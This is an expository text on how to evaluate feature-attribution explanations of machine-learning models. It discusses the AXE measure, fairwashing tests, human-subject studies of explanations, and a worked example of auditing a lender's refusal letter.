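Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for measuring the quality of a feature attribution. The first, "local contextualization", is that a measure should not always favour the same explanation for everybody. The second, "model relativism", is that it should not always favour the same explanation for different models. The third, "on-manifold evaluation", is that the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike any in the real data, such as applicants with negative incomes. Comparing every explanation with a linear model's coefficients breaks the first principle, and PGI and PGU break the third.

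Their own measure, AXE, is meant to satisfy all three without a reference explanation. To score the explanation of one applicant's result, a program takes the *n* features with the largest importance numbers and finds the *k* people most similar to the applicant on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision about the applicant by averaging the model's decisions about those people. If the explanation picked out features that matter, people who share them should mostly have got the same decision.

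The program repeats this for everyone in the data, using the top features from each person's own explanation. With *v* people, where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the model's decision about person *i* and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the guess, the score is the share of correct guesses:

$$\text{AXE}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{i=1}^{v}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicted diabetes for one patient. Four methods each explained the prediction differently. In a test using the top four features and the five most similar people, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. With only five neighbours, the gap between SHAP and integrated gradients is a single person.

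Rawal and colleagues' main experiment concerned "fairwashing", which means making a discriminatory model look fair. Their models based decisions on sex or race when given real people's data, but on a harmless "foil" feature when given the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use to test a model. LIME or SHAP would therefore report the foil as the most important feature. The researchers checked whether each measure would score the explanation that named sex or race higher than one that named a foil.

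AXE scored the correct explanations (0.955 to 1.000) above the foils (0.680 to 0.765) in all ten tests. PGI failed three of the tests and PGU failed seven, because a model built to fool methods that alter the input can also fool measures that alter it.

This is useful to an auditor who suspects a company of disguising its model. It is also close to the best possible case for AXE, because the disguised models based their real decisions on one feature, and the value of that feature is nearly always enough to predict the decision.

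### Whether predictiveness is a neutral standard

AXE gives an explanation a higher score when the features it names predict the model's output. Rawal and colleagues chose this standard because user studies suggest that useful explanations help people predict what a model will do. The lender that refuses anyone with a low income or high debt shows how much the choice of standard affects an evaluation. Suppose half of applicants have a low income and, independently, half have high debt. The table compares a simple perturbation test with the idea behind AXE for explanations that name a single feature.

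| Refused applicant | Feature named | Does changing only this feature reverse the refusal? | Share of people with the same value who were refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debt | Income | No | 100% |
| Low income and high debt | Debt | No | 100% |
| Low income only | Income | Yes | 100% |
| Low income only | Debt | No | 50% |

For the applicant with only a low income, the explanation that names income scores better on both tests. For the applicant with both a low income and debt, neither explanation passes the perturbation test, but both score perfectly on AXE. The perturbation test measures whether changing a feature would have been enough to get the loan, while AXE measures whether knowing the feature is enough to predict the refusal. An applicant who planned to pay off the debt and reapply would need the perturbation result, and a perfect AXE score would mislead them.

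AXE selects the top features by the size of their numbers, ignoring sign, so two explanations could get identical scores even if they disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the applicant.

A more serious limitation is that AXE uses only the data and the model's outputs. In the lender example, each applicant's income appears both on a form and in a tax record, but the model reads only the form. Because the two figures always match, the tax record predicts the model's decisions as well as the form does, so an explanation that names either one gets the same score. AXE could reject an explanation that named the applicant's age, but it could not help someone work out which record to correct.

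Using on-manifold evaluation thus means siding with the researchers in the Shapley value dispute who did not want to run the model on impossible applicants. Without testing an applicant whose form and tax record disagree, evaluators can't find out which of them the model uses. The same limitation would make AXE unsafe for settling the argument about COMPAS. If race closely tracked criminal history, an explanation that named race could score well even if the system never used race. The fairwashing experiment couldn't expose this weakness because every model in it used the protected feature.

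Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply AXE to sets of equally accurate models. They want explanations to show when two such models work differently, so that a company can choose the fairer one, and they conclude that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. The results are those of the fairwashing experiment. The conclusion is too strong because AXE can only distinguish models that make different predictions about the people in the data, as Rawal and colleagues also write. If one model uses the form and another uses the tax record, their predictions are identical, so every explanation gets the same score for both, even though these are the equally accurate models that are hardest to tell apart.

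Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make a related objection to measures of how well an explanation reproduces a model's output. They argue that reproducing the output doesn't show that the explanation describes how the model reached it. They built synthetic benchmarks in response, but these also need a reference.

Judging explanations by their predictiveness is therefore another choice of purpose. It suits someone who wants to anticipate a model's decisions about people like those in the data, or an auditor looking for a hidden pattern, but not someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses or what would change its decision. AXE still improves on PGI for its own purpose, and the AXE paper describes that purpose clearly enough for readers to see its limits.

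### Testing explanations on people

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim set out the usual framework for evaluating explanations in 2017. Liao, Zhang and colleagues summarize its three levels in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task, such as refused applicants deciding what to do next. Human-grounded evaluation uses people doing a simplified task, such as volunteers answering questions about a sample letter. Functionally grounded evaluation uses measures that don't involve people, such as PGI and AXE. Each level is cheaper to run than the one before, but gives less direct evidence of whether an explanation helps people with the real task.

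The easiest way to involve people is to ask whether they find an explanation satisfying. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that an explanation can make people believe they understand a system when they don't. They cite a well-known 1978 experiment in which people let someone use a photocopier ahead of them for a "reason" that contained no information. Tests of what people have learned can contradict their own reports. For example, people who looked at a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which it need not be, even though the drawing showed the model exactly.

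A better test might be to show people an explanation and have them predict the model's output. Researchers call this a simulatability test, and AXE in effect automates it, using similar cases in place of people. But according to Liao and colleagues, a 2020 study by Buçinca and others found that such tests are poor predictors of whether explanations will help with real tasks. One reason is that predicting an output and using it require different knowledge. A doctor who uses an AI's diagnosis needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, but someone could learn to predict every diagnosis without learning which ones are mistakes.

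Liao and colleagues examined how much the criteria for a good explanation depend on what the explanation is used for. They asked 35 experts in XAI and 32 people with experience of financial investing to rate 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The experts considered up to six uses, and the investors considered five. The table gives the two groups' combined ratings for three of the uses.

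| The explanation should... | Learning what an AI can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| be faithful to the AI | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| be easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| cover everything the AI uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| reflect the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| help with choosing what to do next | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |

Auditors in these scenarios needed a faithful and complete explanation and could tolerate one that was hard to read. People getting to know a system cared more about understanding it quickly. The criteria that the experts rated highest depended on what the explanation was used for, but did not differ significantly between fields such as lending and medicine. The investors rated personalization higher than the experts did, at 3.88 against 3.14 across all uses. Both groups gave high ratings to explanations that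 state their limits, which few XAI methods provide.

These are 67 people's opinions about imagined tasks, so the exact numbers don't mean much. None of the scenarios covered how a refused applicant would use an explanation. In the lending scenario, the AI's user was the person evaluating the application. The survey is good evidence that a single ranking of explanation methods would suit some users badly, but weaker evidence about what any particular user needs.

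Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights to give a method one overall score for each use. This would be a mistake if it let other strengths make up for falsehood. With the auditing ratings as weights, an explanation with no faithfulness but perfect scores on the other 11 criteria would score 89%. If someone relies on an explanation as an account of the model, it should have to be faithful before its other scores count.

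Moshkovitz and colleagues have a better proposal for connecting automatic measures with studies of people. They would treat each measure as a hypothesis about a particular task. Researchers would first test whether explanations with higher scores help people with that task, and only then use the score in place of more studies. They would need to test each use separately, because a measure that works for engineers looking for bugs might be useless for applicants.

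### Whether explanations improve decisions

Four controlled studies from 2026 tested explanations on people making decisions, with mixed results. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Without an explanation, they were right 50.2% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Five kinds of explanation included for comparison raised this to between 51.2% and 55.2%. Explanations from a language model trained on records of how people decide raised it to 63.8%.

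The same study shows that testing explanations on simulated people can make them seem more helpful than they are. When a language model stood in for a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time with explanations that had not been through this training, while real people who read them did little better than chance. Training on a language model's decisions instead of people's also produced worse explanations. They were the best of the five comparison kinds, but people who read them were right only 55.2% of the time.

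The other studies also compared explanations with simpler help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study was small, so the drop may be due to chance, but explanations showed no sign of helping people catch the AI's mistakes.

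In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read explanations written to persuade. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In that study, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation derived from a definition of fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer, but definitions of fairness can conflict, so the benefit may not hold under a different definition.

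Explanations can evidently improve decisions, but adding one to a prediction doesn't guarantee a better decision. Nor do better decisions prove that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation whenever its answer was wrong, would have done very well in these experiments without giving faithful explanations.

Even the quality of a decision can be hard to score. Researchers often say people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in a 2023 blog post and the discussion below it, objects that this definition penalizes sensible behaviour. Suppose an AI is right 76% of the time, a person working alone is right 60% of the time, and the person can't tell which cases the AI gets wrong. The person does best by always accepting the advice, but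 the usual definition would count this as overreliance in 24% of cases. An explanation that led them to reject some advice at random would appear to reduce overreliance while making their decisions worse. A fair evaluation compares what people did with the best they could have done with the information they had.

All four studies concern people who make decisions with an AI's help. A refused applicant instead has to choose how to respond to a decision someone else has already made.

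### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation can be informative even if nobody agrees on the correct explanation, as long as it reports what it compared with what. Moshkovitz and colleagues give authors a checklist that covers much of this. It asks for a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness suited to the goal, a concrete use, and a trial with the intended users. The disagreement between methods and the trouble with AXE and PGI suggest adding the reference behind each score and how much the answer changes under other defensible choices.

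The table applies this to the applicant who scored 20 points for income and 30 for credit history, when the pass mark was 75. The lender's letter lists income first and credit history second.

| What to report | For this letter |
|---|---|
| The question | On which factor did the applicant fall furthest short of people who barely qualified? |
| The reference | The points the system awarded, and that group's averages of 35 and 40 over a stated period |
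| The spread | Comparing with all applicants, which is also lawful, puts credit history first |
| The recipient and the task | Refused applicants choosing what to change before they reapply |
| The next step | Seeing the records behind each score, correcting them and having the lender recalculate |

An inspector can use the first two rows to check the letter. The shortfalls are 15 and 10, so the letter is accurate. The third row shows that the order of the reasons would change under the other official comparison. The two comparisons are for different questions, so this change isn't an error, and averaging the comparisons would only hide it.

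The spread means something else when methods are supposed to answer the *same* question. If a lender with a neural network ran its sampling program 20 times and income came first in only 11, the letter should not present income as the main reason. Mahale proposed a rule for circuits that accepts a finding only if enough analyses agree on it, which is one way to set a limit. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several measures with different reasonable settings and comparing every score with that of a random explanation. The comparison is sensible because a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing whether random explanations get 0.5 or 0.69.

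The test in the fourth row requires human participants. The lender could show the letter to volunteers and ask them to choose between two plans: raising income from 20 points to 35, or raising credit history from 30 to 55. Only the second plan reaches the pass mark. Readers who trust the order of the reasons will choose the first, in which case the letter would have passed the accuracy test but failed the usefulness test. If the lender included the points and the pass mark in the letter, readers could work out the totals themselves, and a second trial would show whether they did.

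To test the last row, the lender could add someone else's missed payments to some of the sample files and count how many readers ask to see the record. A letter that made nobody suspicious would do little to help an applicant with a real mistake in their file. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that explanation methods rarely specify who can change what in response to an explanation. In their survey, 13 of the 34 people had been unable to fit explanations into their work. The problem is worse for applicants, because even a perfect understanding of the score doesn't help them if nobody at the lender will correct it.

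Sokol and Vogt recommend testing the parts of an explanation system separately, such as the program that calculates the reasons, the wording and the way people receive the explanation. This would help the lender find out what went wrong. If applicants choose the wrong plan, the calculation may be at fault, or it may be correct but badly worded. Sokol and Vogt also suggest that counterfactual explanations need few further tests on people, since researchers have already tested them thoroughly. This seems too generous, because people can understand a counterfactual perfectly and still not learn that their credit file is wrong.

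### How an explanation can still fail

If explanations can answer different questions and people can judge them by different standards, a company might always find a standard that its explanation meets. Bordt and colleagues raised this worry about banks. Hullman, reporting on a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, writes that a company can easily produce "something faithful by some definition while hiding important information".

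Even with many possible standards, an explanation can be wrong once the lender has specified which question it answers. "You would have qualified with 15 more points for income" is false of this applicant, whose total would have been 65. "Income was your largest shortfall" is true compared with people who barely qualified, but false compared with all applicants. An explanation that names the tax record is wrong as an account of the model's inputs, however well it predicts the model's decisions. If a lender makes several claims in one letter, each needs its own test, so the letter can fail in more ways.

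A true answer also fails if the lender offers it as the answer to a different question. Income was the largest shortfall in one comparison, but the lender would be giving bad advice if it used the letter to tell the applicant to work on income for that reason. The evaluator should therefore test both what the letter literally states and what readers will take it to mean.

A lender has the most freedom to choose a standard that suits it when it can see the results first. It would have less if it had to commit to the question, the method and the comparison group before seeing anyone's result, and to publish unfavorable scores. Researchers do something similar when they preregister an experiment. An auditor with access to the model could repeat the calculation to check whether the lender had followed its plan.

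A lender that commits to a question in advance can still choose a convenient one. The lender that told a woman how much more she needed to earn could have preregistered that question, answered it accurately for every applicant, and passed every test of its answers without telling her whether her sex made a difference. An evaluation that uses only the lender's questions can't detect this omission, so some questions have to come from applicants, or from a regulator acting for them.
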